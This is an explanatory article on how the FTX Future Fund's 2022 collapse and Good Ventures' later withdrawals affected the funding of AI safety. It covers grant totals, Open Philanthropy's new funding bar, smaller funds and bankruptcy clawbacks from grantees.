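# How the FTX Future Fund's collapse and Good Ventures' 2024 withdrawals affected AI safety

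## Who paid for AI safety work before FTX collapsed?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. The companies that build AI do some of it. In the early 2020s, small nonprofits, university groups and people working alone did most of the rest, with most of their funding coming from a few rich donors. The field then lost money from two of those donors. The FTX Future Fund disappeared within days in November 2022 because the cryptocurrency exchange behind it failed. Good Ventures, a much older foundation, remained the field's main source of money but chose in 2024 to stop funding certain kinds of work.

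Most of these donors had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to figure out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many accepted longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and funders used the word "longtermist" for spending on AI risk, biosecurity and related causes. Published totals often don't separate AI from other longtermist spending, which makes the old accounts hard to read. Longtermist causes received the smaller part of the movement's giving. *Historical EA funding data*, one observer's 2022 tally of public grants, lists $2.6 billion since 2012, about 63% of it for global health.

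### Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures

The largest funder was Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana. It became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017).

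Open Philanthropy mainly advised donors. *Governance*, a page on its website that postdates the FTX collapse, describes how grants are made. Staff at the Open Philanthropy LLC investigate a possible grantee and recommend a grant, which a separate legal entity then awards. That entity is most often the Good Ventures Foundation, but it can also be a donor-advised fund (a charitable account from which a donor suggests gifts) or an Open Philanthropy affiliate. Good Ventures had no employees and relied on Open Philanthropy's staff for research. Tuna and Moskovitz held two of the four seats on each of Open Philanthropy's two boards, and Tuna chaired both.

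The couple therefore helped to govern Open Philanthropy, which recommended grants, and their foundation, Good Ventures, decided whether to fund those grants. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy could be convinced of a project's worth and still have no money to give it if Good Ventures declined and no other donor stepped in.

It is hard to tell how much of this money reached AI safety. Karnofsky and Berger's *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* reports more than $400 million in recommended grants for 2021, including $300 million for GiveWell's recommended charities, which work mainly on global health. Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* reports more than $650 million for 2022, including $350 million for GiveWell's recommended charities. Both reviews name AI grantees, including Redwood Research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as intended, and the Centre for the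 Governance of AI, but neither gives a total for AI.

Berger reported that about 30% of all Open Philanthropy funding through 2022 had gone to longtermist areas. That share of its 2022 funding would be $195 million, but the true figure may be lower. After $350 million for GiveWell's charities, about $300 million remained for everything else, and this may also have funded a one-off $150 million programme to support other foundations' global health and wellbeing work. A range of $150 million to $200 million seems fair for 2022. The same calculation for 2021 gives about $100 million at most.

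Open Philanthropy's public grants database lists about $336 million in AI safety grants from 2017 to around 2023, or a little under $50 million a year. This average is more reliable than any single year's total, because annual totals fluctuate when multi-year grants are counted in the year of the award. For example, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley received $11 million in 2021 that was meant to last five years.

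### The smaller funds

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) was a smaller funder than Open Philanthropy. It mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, using recommendations from several independent evaluators. SFF has granted about $53 million for AI safety since 2019, but it gave roughly $30 million of that in 2023, after FTX collapsed. It gave the other $23 million or so over the four years before the collapse.

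The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) worked on an even smaller scale. It takes donations and makes mostly small grants to individuals and young projects. Its median AI safety grant is about $25,000, a tenth of Open Philanthropy's. A researcher who wanted six months' salary to test an idea would have gone to the LTFF first. It was only partly independent of Open Philanthropy, which supplied between 40% and 45% of its money in 2022, so adding the two funders' totals counts some dollars twice.

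### What the Future Fund was

The Future Fund joined this small group in late February 2022. The fund, the arm of the FTX Foundation devoted to humanity's long-term prospects, planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. Most of the foundation's money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's chief executive. Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M* also lists Caroline Ellison, who co-led his trading firm Alameda Research, and the FTX executives Gary Wang and Nishad Singh as major contributors. The New York Times later reported that Ellison, Wang and Singh also made up the foundation's board. All the donors had made their fortunes at these two linked companies, and the board had no members from outside them.

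The best record of the fund's work is its own *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022). After four months, the fund reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. It described the year as a test of funding models, and had spent the money in three ways.

Through regranting, the fund gave more than 100 people budgets to make grants at their own discretion, ranging from $100,000 to a few million dollars. At least 50 others could recommend grants but had no budget. The fund's staff screened each proposal, chiefly for possible harms and conflicts of interest, and usually answered within 72 hours. They also paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants. The fund set aside more than $100 million for this experiment, though by June over half of the regrantors had made no grants.

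The fund advertised its open call for three weeks, received over 1,700 applications and funded 69 of them, or 4%. Staff found the remaining projects through their own contacts. There were only 25 of these, but they received more than half of the money.

| Route | All grants | All money | AI grants | AI money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | 60 | $11M |
| Open call | 69 | $27M | 15 | $5M |
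| Staff-led | 25 | $73M | 1 | $5M |
| Total | 262 | $132M | 76 | $20M |

(The columns of money do not add up exactly because Beckstead and colleagues rounded each entry.)

AI received 29% of the grants but only 15% of the money. Biosecurity and disaster recovery received $30 million across 30 grants, and projects to build the effective altruism movement received $34 million across 61. The typical AI grant was small, though one regrant of $5 million went to Ought, a nonprofit building a research assistant called Elicit on top of language models. If the fund classed that grant under AI, as seems likely, the other 59 AI regrants averaged about $100,000. Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for AI safety research, and Andi Peng received $42,600 for salary and computing. More than 20 students, most of them in AI safety, received between $3,000 and $20,000 each for a summer's work. Lionel Levine, a mathematician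 at Cornell, received one of the larger grants, $1.5 million through the open call, to study alignment theory, the question of how to make an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend.

The $20 million labelled "Artificial Intelligence" understates what the field stood to lose, because some money that mattered to AI safety was listed under other headings. The $2 million for Lightcone Infrastructure helped to run an office for effective altruist organisations and LessWrong, a web forum where much of the field's discussion takes place. Another $14 million or so was for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups. The New York Times pointed out that two of the fund's leaders, Nick Beckstead and William MacAskill, sat on that centre's boards.

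The fund's staff had expected the best staff-led grants to "largely get funded anyway", and their experience generally confirmed this. By contrast, they thought a majority of the regrants were opportunities they would not otherwise have known about. The staff were judging their own work after four months, and the LTFF might have known about projects that the Future Fund did not. Even so, their assessment suggests that the $73 million in large staff-led grants was easier to replace than the regrants, which made up most of the fund's AI safety grants and about half of its AI safety money.

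### Why the totals disagree

Several sources give larger figures for FTX's giving. Fortune (2022) reported that the Future Fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September 2022. Based on the fund's web pages, the cryptocurrency news site ChainCatcher reported in *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) that the $160 million covered only staff commitments and that regrantors had promised another $50 million.

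Either could be right. In June, Beckstead and colleagues expected to make another $25 million of grants soon, which would bring the total, including regrants, from $132 million to $157 million, close to the $160 million figure. ChainCatcher's version requires much faster growth over the summer, from about $100 million to $160 million in staff decisions alone. It is also hard to reconcile with Gamboa (2022), of the Associated Press, who reported that the FTX Foundation and related nonprofits claimed $190 million in donations to all causes. That is less than the Future Fund's share would be under ChainCatcher's version, unless the $190 million left out promises. The fund's public lists don't settle the question, because they seem to have lagged behind its decisions. In a reply to Smith (2022), *How can I access information about FTX Fund grants*, a commenter added up the archived entries and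 got $132,745,920, close to the roughly $132 million that the fund had reported in June. The safest estimate is between $160 million and $210 million.

After the collapse, the press reported a much larger figure. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* (December 2022) repeated a New York Times report that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. Of this, $500 million was an investment in Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. FTX received shares in return, which its bankruptcy estate later sold. The investment funded the growth of an AI company with a strong interest in safety, and none of it was available to nonprofits or graduate students. The remaining amount, about $30 million, was the Future Fund's spending on AI safety. This is consistent with the $20 million that the fund had reported in June, plus further grants over the summer.

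### Was it the second-largest funder?

Accounts of this period often rank the Future Fund second among longtermist funders. For AI safety that holds up, on the rough estimates below.

| Funder | AI safety, 2021 | AI safety, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | about $50M (long-run average) | about $50M (long-run average) |
| FTX Future Fund | none | about $30M committed |
| SFF | about $6M (average for 2019 to 2022) | about $6M (same average) |
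| LTFF | perhaps $1M to $3M | perhaps $1M to $3M |

On these numbers, the Future Fund gave or promised about a third of the four funders' total for AI safety in 2022, after giving nothing in 2021. Open Philanthropy's real total for either year could differ from its average by tens of millions of dollars, but SFF and the LTFF gave too little for any plausible correction to change the funders' ranking.

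Across all longtermist causes, the Future Fund and Open Philanthropy made roughly equal new commitments in 2022. The Future Fund committed between $160 million and $210 million in about six months, compared with perhaps $150 million to $200 million from Open Philanthropy over the whole year. But Open Philanthropy had been giving for much longer, and it honored its commitments. Its finances were also weaker than its grant totals suggest, because its available assets lost almost half their value during 2022, as Berger reported.

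### Money paid, promised and expected

By November 2022, grantees had received only some of the money the Future Fund had committed. They could spend it, but the bankruptcy estate might demand it back (a "clawback"). Nobody has published how much they had received, but it can be estimated. In a Bloomberg report reprinted by the magazine Financial Advisor, one unnamed person familiar with the matter said that some $90 million in promised Future Fund grants would never be paid. Subtracting that from the fund's commitments leaves between $70 million and $120 million paid out. This estimate relies on a single anonymous source, and it may be slightly high because at least two organisations, Our World in Data and the research nonprofit MITRE, had noticed warning signs months earlier and never went ahead with their grants.

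People had been promised the $90 million in writing but had not received it. Large grants are often paid in instalments, and a grantee may hire staff once the first arrives. Fortune reported that the news organisation ProPublica, for example, had a grant from another Bankman-Fried charity, Building a Stronger Future, and learned that the payments due in April 2023 and April 2024 were on hold. Its leaders told employees that they would use other resources to continue the work. A two-person AI safety project with one funder generally had no other resources to use.

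The collapse also took away money that the fund had not promised to anyone in particular. The fund had talked of up to $1 billion a year, and its regrantors still had at least half of their $100 million to hand out at the end of the summer. People started organisations, left jobs or put off approaching other donors because a large, quick funder seemed certain to be there the next year. This money doesn't appear in any list of grants, but compared with what people in the field had expected shortly before the collapse, it was probably the largest loss, at several hundred million dollars a year across longtermist causes.

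### November 2022

In early November 2022, CoinDesk published a report on the financial ties between FTX and Alameda Research. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, much of which FTX had already spent, invested or given away. On 10 November the Future Fund's whole team resigned in an open letter signed by Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit, Ketan Ramakrishnan and MacAskill. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, reported that they cited possible "deception or dishonesty" and were devastated that the fund would probably be unable to honor many committed grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, less than nine months after the fund had opened. In June 2024 Good Ventures, which was still solvent and the field's largest source of money, announced that it would stop funding a handful of sub-causes, some of them within AI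 safety, that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking.

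## How did the remaining funders respond to the loss of FTX money?

Open Philanthropy held no money in FTX, but within days of the collapse in November 2022 it paused most new longtermist commitments, including those for growing the effective altruism movement. Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, announced the pause and hoped it would last about a month, while staff worked out how much more selective they had to be.

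During the pause, Open Philanthropy kept its existing commitments and was willing to fund core grantees if a gap in funding would have badly disrupted their work. It also kept making some new grants, mostly urgent ones that seemed very likely to meet any new standard. Everyone else could still apply, but in most cases staff would not evaluate the application until the pause ended.

Karnofsky gave several reasons for raising the funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will still make a grant. People who had relied on FTX would now apply to Open Philanthropy, which would have to turn down a larger share of applicants. Open Philanthropy also had less to give, partly because the share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company, had fallen. Karnofsky thought outsiders exaggerated this problem. Meta made up less of Tuna and Moskovitz's portfolio than some people assumed,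 and press estimates of the couple's wealth left out money already in foundations. The longtermist community was also growing, and Open Philanthropy's spending with it. The bar would probably have risen somewhat even if FTX had survived.

### The emergency applications

Later that month, in *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* (2022), Open Philanthropy invited Future Fund grantees to apply for help. Anyone in its longtermist areas whom the collapse had affected could apply, including people who had expected a regrant from an FTX grantee. The form was short, and one applicant reported that the instructions were to attach what they had sent the Future Fund and write nothing new. Staff aimed to answer within six weeks, or sooner for urgent cases.

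Staff said they would give some weight to stability and continuity for these applicants, but would otherwise judge their applications like any others. They warned that they might reject a sizeable fraction.

Grantees who had been paid but feared a clawback could apply for replacement funds. One reader suggested that Open Philanthropy guarantee grantees against clawbacks, which might cost little and would spare many people worry. Another replied that a guarantee could backfire, because an estate has more reason to sue a graduate student who has a rich backer. Open Philanthropy's staff did not expect to offer one.

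Bastian Stern of Open Philanthropy invited other donors giving at least six figures to either contribute to the effort or, with the applicants' permission, receive applications directly.

There seems to be no public total for these emergency grants. Open Philanthropy reports $753,162 for the career transitions of individual Future Fund grantees, less than 1% of the roughly $90 million that the Future Fund promised but never paid. Open Philanthropy lists its grants to affected organisations among its ordinary grants, so the full programme was certainly larger, perhaps many times larger.

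### How Open Philanthropy set the new bar

The pause ended around the end of December. On 30 January 2023, Karnofsky, writing again for Open Philanthropy, explained what had replaced it. Staff first ranked nearly all the longtermist grants they had made in the previous 18 months, along with a number of grants from FTX-linked funders. They ranked one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. They relied on rough estimates of impact and on grantmakers' intuitions. In some cases they split a grant into parts, because an organisation's first $1 million might do much more good than its second.

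To set a budget, they then assumed that longtermist work would receive 30% to 50% of all the money available to Open Philanthropy, and estimated how much they could give each year if they spent that share over 20 to 50 years. Karnofsky noted that the choice between 20 and 50 years made no huge difference to the annual figure. This is because unspent money earns a return. At 5% a year, for example, $1 billion would pay out about $80 million a year for 20 years, or $55 million a year for 50.

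They then divided the ranked list into tiers, with the best grants in tier 1, and calculated the cost of funding everything down to a given tier. With what Karnofsky called "a heavy dose of intuition", they decided to fund everything in tier 4 or better. Grantmakers could also fund tier 5 under some conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate, but they were wary of implying that the support would last.

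By dollar value, about 40% of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist grantmaking over those 18 months fell in tier 4 or better, and about 70% in tier 5 or better. Between 30% and 60% of the money would therefore have failed the new test, and Karnofsky's best guess was 45%. He stressed that failing it did not make those grants bad.

He also expected Open Philanthropy's total longtermist spending to stay flat or rise. If almost half of its past grantmaking fell below the bar and total spending did not shrink, a lot of money had to move from the kinds of projects it used to support to new applicants, including people who had lost their FTX funding.

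Karnofsky acknowledged that the method had no strong theoretical basis. Ideally, a funder would estimate the value per dollar of every present and future grant, find the weakest one it would ever make, and fund everything better than that. He had seen several attempts at this and trusted none of them enough to act on the results, so he chose a funding bar that gave a sustainable rate of spending.

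That rate was cautious. Karnofsky wrote that spending under the new bar would have to roughly double to use up the capital within about 20 years. Since the Future Fund's 2022 commitments had been about as large as Open Philanthropy's own longtermist grants, Open Philanthropy could, on its own assumptions, have taken on nearly all of the Future Fund's 2022 programme and still had money for about two decades. It held back because Karnofsky expected good opportunities to grow faster than its capital over the next few years, and he wanted to be able to fund them.

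Grantees could not easily tell whether they met the bar, because Karnofsky defined it by comparison with past grants he did not name. Readers asked him to publish the tiers, and people from Lightcone Infrastructure and the think tank Rethink Priorities offered to have their own tiers made public. Others objected that the ranking was hasty, that a small error could move a grant by a whole tier, and that outsiders would read it as a verdict on organisations.

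### Why the loss reached people who never took FTX money

An invented example shows how one funder's failure makes another more selective. Two foundations, North and South, fund projects that cost $1 million each and are scored by how much good they would do. North has $4 million a year. South has $2 million a year, which it spends on projects B (score 9) and D (score 7).

| What happens | North's budget | What North funds | Lowest score funded |
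|---|---|---|---|
| South is still open | $4M | A (10), C (8), E (6), F (5) | 5 |
| South closes, so B and D apply to North | $4M | A (10), B (9), C (8), D (7) | 7 |
| North's shares fall in value | $3M | A (10), B (9), C (8) | 8 |
| A new project, G (9.5), applies | $3M | A (10), G (9.5), B (9) | 9 |

When South closes, its former grantees carry on, but projects E and F lose their grants even though South never funded them. North still spends $4 million, so no cut appears in its accounts. The last two rows add Karnofsky's other reasons, a fall in assets and a growing pool of applicants, and each raises the bar further.

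In practice, the loss doesn't always fall on the weakest projects. B might run out of money before North can evaluate it, and North's staff may overrate E because they have known its founders for years.

Several readers commented on Karnofsky's November announcement that how far the bar should rise also depends on how long the shortage will last. If North expects its shares to recover and to fund projects that score 6 again in two years, it makes little sense to reject a project that scores 7 today. By this argument, Open Philanthropy should have reacted strongly to the loss of FTX, which was permanent, and much less to the fall in Meta's share price. One reader wanted it to spend considerably more over the following year. Another doubted that every project FTX had backed should be rescued, and preferred three-month exit grants to give people time to find other work.

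Open Philanthropy's assets later recovered, and it gave away more than $750 million across all causes in 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of Open Philanthropy's own review of that year. Nobody could have relied on this recovery in November 2022, but it supports the view of the readers who thought a temporary fall in assets was a poor reason to turn good projects away.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

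The clearest increase came from Jaan Tallinn. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (Ville and Jona, 2023) estimates that SFF's grants for all causes were roughly $18 million in 2022 and $21 million in the first half of 2023, with another $9 million to $21 million expected by the end of the year. McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (2023, updated in 2025) estimates that about $30 million of the 2023 money went to AI safety, including money from Lightspeed Grants, a new programme that Tallinn mainly funded.

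SFF's giving fell by more than half between 2023 and 2024, to $19.9 million, of which McAleese classed $13.2 million as AI safety. This left less SFF money available to the organisations that had used it to replace FTX funding in 2023.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's difficult year

The Long-Term Future Fund gave out less money after the FTX Future Fund closed, and its finances got worse. It made about 250 grants totaling around $10 million in 2022 (Long-Term Future Fund, 2023) and gave out $6.7 million in 2023, by McAleese's count.

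In August 2023 Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, which houses the LTFF, wrote in *EA Funds organizational update* that the LTFF could find $1 million a month of projects worth supporting, even with the stricter bar it had adopted after the FTX collapse. He expected about $120,000 a month from donors and $240,000 from Open Philanthropy, which would leave $640,000 a month of good projects unfunded.

Linch (2023), one of the fund's managers, attributed the fall in donations mainly to the FTX crash, which had sent many other longtermist organisations looking for money, but also to weak technology shares and cryptocurrency prices. Many small donors had made their money in the same industries as the large ones, so they also gave less when donations were most needed.

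Open Philanthropy also replaced its fixed grants to the LTFF with a match. It would give $2 for every $1 from other donors for six months, up to $3.5 million. The LTFF's chair, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, would step down. Parikh explained that after the Future Fund closed, both organisations had become keener on having a grantmaker visibly independent of Open Philanthropy, so that small projects would rely less on a single funder. The aim was sensible, but the new arrangement made the LTFF's income less certain in the short run. It also brought little new money into the field, because the matching funds would otherwise have gone to other longtermist grants, according to Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy.

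The appeal worked fairly well. By 13 September the fund had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match, and Linch no longer thought the fund was very short of money for the next six months. By 21 December donors had used up the match, which implies that they gave about $1.75 million and Open Philanthropy gave $3.5 million. That is a total of $5.25 million in under five months, compared with a target of roughly $6 million over six months.

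The harm was mostly to people who applied before the money came in. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager of the LTFF, wanted to support between a third and a half of the AI safety applications in one batch, but the fund was on course to support far fewer. Oliver Habryka, another manager, pointed to researchers who had just finished the training programme SERI MATS and needed money quickly to continue their projects. Both were quoted in a fundraising appeal, but the drop in the LTFF's grants over the year supports their accounts.

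### Emergency money and Manifund

Smaller grants were available sooner. On 13 November 2022, two days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding* (Woods, Spartz and Spartz, 2022) offered Future Fund grantees bridge grants of less than $10,000, which could cover a month or two of rent and living costs but not a year's salary. The money came from Nonlinear and individual donors. Nonlinear described the budget as small, and soon closed applications and referred people to Open Philanthropy and SFF.

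Ville and Jona counted five new grantmakers that opened in 2023. Four of them had committed a total of $8.5 million to $9.7 million, not all of it for AI. More than half of that was Lightspeed's $5 million, which came from an existing AI safety donor.

Manifund, the charitable arm of the prediction-market company Manifold Markets, copied the Future Fund's regranting. It began with 14 regrantors, who had budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each and about $2 million in total to give away over six months. An anonymous donor supplied $1.5 million of that. Manifund published every grant along with the regrantor's name and reasons, whereas much of the Future Fund's regranting had not been public. It also let anyone add money to a regrantor's budget. Its regrantors were volunteers, partly because Austin Chen, one of its founders, suspected that paying regrantors had created bad incentives at the Future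 Fund.

Manifund compared its $2 million with the roughly $100 million that the Future Fund had set aside for regrantors, who had not given most of it away by June 2022. They had given $11 million to AI by then, and Manifund replaced less than a fifth of even that amount. Its programme has stayed small, with $5.1 million in 331 grants since it began, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*.

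Small early grants can still matter a lot. In August 2023 four Manifund regrantors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, an AI safety research group. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reports that Timaeus later merged with Resolution and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Manifund chose this example while raising money, and most of its grants will have led to nothing comparable, but it shows what the field could lose when a promising group can't find early funding.

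### How much did they replace?

The table below compares the same funders over three years. The LTFF's row assumes that two-thirds of its grants went to AI safety, and includes money the fund received from Open Philanthropy. Its 2022 figure is therefore higher than the $1 million to $3 million estimated earlier. SFF's 2022 range runs from its four-year average to two-thirds of what it gave to all causes that year.

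| Funder | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | about $50M (long-run average) | $46M | $64M |
| FTX Future Fund | about $30M committed | none | none |
| SFF | $6M to $12M | $30M | $13M |
| LTFF | $7M | $4M | $4M |
| Manifund | none | up to $2M | $1.5M |
| Total | $93M to $99M | about $82M | about $82M |

The total fell by about 15% in 2023 and did not recover in 2024. The remaining funders gave between $63 million and $69 million in 2022, and $13 million to $19 million more than that in each of the next two years. This increase was about half of the $30 million that FTX had committed. Tallinn supplied nearly all of it in 2023, and Open Philanthropy supplied most of it in 2024.

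Other estimates of the drop vary. In July 2023 McAleese projected that the main funders would give 30% less that year than in 2022, but Ville and Jona thought he had set Open Philanthropy's share too low. One reader of the 2025 update to *Historical EA funding data* calculated that grants for all longtermist causes fell by 13% between 2022 and 2024, which is close to the drop in the table.

Counting only the money that grantees received changes the comparison. The Future Fund paid out roughly half of what it had promised. If that holds for its AI grants, about $15 million reached AI safety in 2022, and the field's income was around $80 million in all three years. By this measure, the field stopped growing but did not shrink. People still felt a severe shortage because they had planned on more money and more of them were applying. In July 2023, the alignment researcher John Wentworth, whom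 Ville and Jona quote, wrote that grantmakers who used to lack good projects now lacked money.

Open Philanthropy was short of staff as well as money. Ajeya Cotra, who worked there, said in September 2023 that all its AI teams were understaffed, and she was the only grantmaker working mainly on technical safety. Some projects probably went without a grant because nobody had time to evaluate them.

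All of these totals leave money out. McAleese's full count for 2024 is $111.2 million, because he includes sources such as the US National Science Foundation ($10 million) and a grant programme run by OpenAI ($9.9 million). Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) implies that donors gave $450 million to $750 million to AI safety and security in 2024, since it estimates climate philanthropy at $9 billion to $15 billion a year and says that is about 20 times as much. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists about $400 million from Coefficient Giving alone in 2025. Unless Coefficient Giving's grants rose sixfold in a year, the narrower counts must miss a great deal, probably because they define AI safety more strictly and rely on published grants. Open Philanthropy may therefore have replaced much more of the FTX money than the table suggests.

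Those larger sums went mainly to organisations, while individuals and new projects had fewer sources of funding. In 2022 the LTFF gave them about $7 million for AI safety, and by June the Future Fund had given another $11 million through its open call and regrants, excluding the $5 million for Ought. In 2023 they could get about $4 million from the LTFF, up to $2 million from Manifund and at most $5 million from Lightspeed. Even using the upper figures, the total fell by almost 40%.

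## What happened to the organisations that FTX had funded?

Even grantees who had already received their money from FTX risked a clawback. American law lets the administrators of a bankrupt firm (its "estate") recover some of the payments the firm made before it failed, to repay the people it owes. FTX mostly owed customers who had lost their deposits.

### How clawbacks work

Within days of FTX's bankruptcy filing on 11 November 2022, Open Philanthropy's managing counsel tried to answer grantees' questions in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022), which describes two kinds of claim.

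A preference claim covers payments made in the 90 days before the filing, which for FTX meant from about mid-August 2022. It exists to stop a failing firm from paying a favoured creditor in full while the others get little. A fraudulent transfer claim covers the two years before the filing, and some state laws extend that further. Despite the name, nobody has to have intended fraud. The estate can win against an innocent recipient by showing that the firm was insolvent when it paid and got less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return.

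Charities have trouble showing that they gave FTX value in return for its money. A caterer who charged FTX $10,000 for a dinner worth $10,000 left the firm no poorer, and so has a good defence. A charity that took $10,000 to study AI safety gave FTX nothing that would help to repay a customer. The research may be worth a lot to the world, but the bankruptcy court is concerned with the creditors. Readers of the counsel's post discussed arguing that the grants had bought FTX a better reputation, though the reader who raised this argument called it cynical.

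Nobody knew how hard the estate would try to recover the money. The counsel thought it would probably ask anyone paid in the last 90 days to return some or all of what they had received. One reader had spoken to lawyers who apparently thought preference claims were "very unlikely" to apply to Future Fund grantees. Another reader pointed out that both could be right, because the estate could send demand letters for almost nothing, while suing would be expensive.

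The estate had two years to decide whom to sue, so grantees could not be sure of keeping their money until November 2024. In the first days, the usual advice was not to spend or return the money, because a grantee who repaid the wrong party might have to pay twice.

Grantees whose money had never arrived could also file a claim if they had a binding agreement. They would then join the unsecured creditors, and the counsel warned that there might be nothing left for them.

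### A grant that is 60% spent

A clawback can cost a small group more than the unspent part of its grant. In an invented example, a funder gives two researchers $200,000 in advance for 20 months of work, and they spend $10,000 a month. When the funder goes bankrupt after 12 months, they have spent $120,000 and have $80,000 left.

| What happens next | Paid to the estate | New money needed to repay the estate | New money needed to finish the work |
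|---|---|---|---|
| The estate never asks, and the group carries on | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| The group freezes its $80,000 until the deadline for lawsuits | $0 | $0 | $80,000, until it can use the frozen money |
| The group returns what it has not spent | $80,000 | $0 | $80,000 |
| The estate recovers the whole grant | $200,000 | $120,000 | $80,000 |

In the last case, the group has to raise $200,000 to complete eight months of research, and it would also have legal bills. A new donor could spend the same $200,000 on 20 months of research by a group with no debts, so even a donor who admired the indebted group's work would have good reason to let it close. A group that freezes its money (second row) has to stop work or find another funder, even if the estate never contacts it.

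If the funder had instead paid in instalments, and had paid only the first $120,000 when it failed, the researchers would have nothing left. They might owe the estate $120,000 while waiting with its other creditors for the promised $80,000.

### What the estate asked for and what it got

In early February 2023 the estate told recipients of FTX payments to return them by the end of the month. According to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*, the notice did not mention the Future Fund or its grantees directly. That April, Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) reported that some academics were trying to repay their grants before anyone ordered them to.

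The largest known repayment in this community came from Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers charity 80,000 Hours and several other projects. In December 2023, Effective Ventures' *EV updates* announced that the two charities had paid FTX's estate $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

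According to a discussion of the court papers that Habryka started, the American charity repaid about $22.5 million and the British one about $4.2 million. In exchange, the estate gave up its claim to about $2.7 million transferred to the American charity in 2018 and 2019. The American charity therefore returned about 89% of all the FTX money it had received.

Effective Ventures repaid the 2022 money in full, which suggests that it thought its legal position was weak. One reader of the court papers also thought its position was weak, but believed it would have had a much better defence for the 2018 money, which arrived more than four years before the bankruptcy, when it was less clear that Alameda was insolvent. But Effective Ventures may also have accepted these terms to avoid a long public fight over stolen money.

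Most of the FTX money given to Effective Ventures' American charity was for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. About $2.5 million was for the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented high school students, and roughly $750,000 was for the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund was badly short of money in 2023, and repaying that amount would have cost it more than a tenth of what it granted that year. Effective Ventures promised that new donations would not go towards the settlement and that its projects would not have to raise more money for it.

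Someone still had to replace the money that the projects had already spent. Effective Ventures said the settlement money was either FTX's own or money whose original donor supported this use, but did not name the donor. Habryka guessed that it was Open Philanthropy. If he was right, some money that Open Philanthropy might have given to new projects went to FTX's creditors instead, and this would not appear as a cut in anyone's budget.

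Effective Ventures also decided to split its projects into independent organisations, each with its own staff and board, over the next year or two. One reason it gave was that the events of 2022 had shown the drawbacks of keeping so many projects within the same legal structure.

### The Alignment Research Center and the Center for AI Safety

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of alignment, had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation. ARC announced in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally, if perhaps not legally, belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. ARC said it would set aside the full amount until it could work out how to return it responsibly.

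ARC called returning its FTX grant an easy decision because it had not spent most of the money and other supporters were happy to replace the funding. It thought the moral question was harder for organisations that had spent their grants on work they would not otherwise have done, and that had worse prospects of raising more.

By 2024 ARC had returned the grant to the estate, less its legal and administrative expenses. It had left itself free to change its mind if FTX's customers unexpectedly got all their money back. In one sense they did, because the estate's investments did well enough to pay about 120% of what it owed them. But the estate valued their claims at November 2022 prices, so customers who had held bitcoin missed a very large rise in its value.

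The estate's dealings with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, were less friendly. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reports that on 25 October 2023 the estate asked the court to let it subpoena CAIS for details of at least $6.5 million that FTX had transferred to the nonprofit in 2022. According to crypto.news' *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety*, the transfers ran from May to September, so some of them fell within the 90-day window. The two sides had spoken by phone in August 2023 and exchanged emails in early October, but the estate complained that CAIS had not voluntarily accounted for the money.

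There seems to be no public record of how this ended or whether CAIS repaid anything. The sum was large for the field, equal to more than a fifth of the roughly $30 million the Future Fund committed to AI safety, though FTX may have paid some of the sum in other ways.

### Why small grantees mostly kept their money

The estate's lawyers told the court in the Effective Ventures case that suing many of the smaller recipients of onward grants would not have been worth the cost. The same was probably true of most people with a Future Fund grant, because the estate was trying to recover billions and most of their grants were small. By June 2022 the fund had made 119 grants of less than $50,000, totalling only $2 million, according to Beckstead and colleagues.

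One such grantee, a freelance researcher who blogs under her first name, Elizabeth, describes her case in *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*. She received $33,000 in the summer of 2022 to find and train research analysts, and had spent 80% of it when FTX failed. Her payments fell outside the 90-day window but well inside the two-year one. She got one email purportedly from the estate, took it for a scam and heard nothing more. The deadline for lawsuits passed in November 2024.

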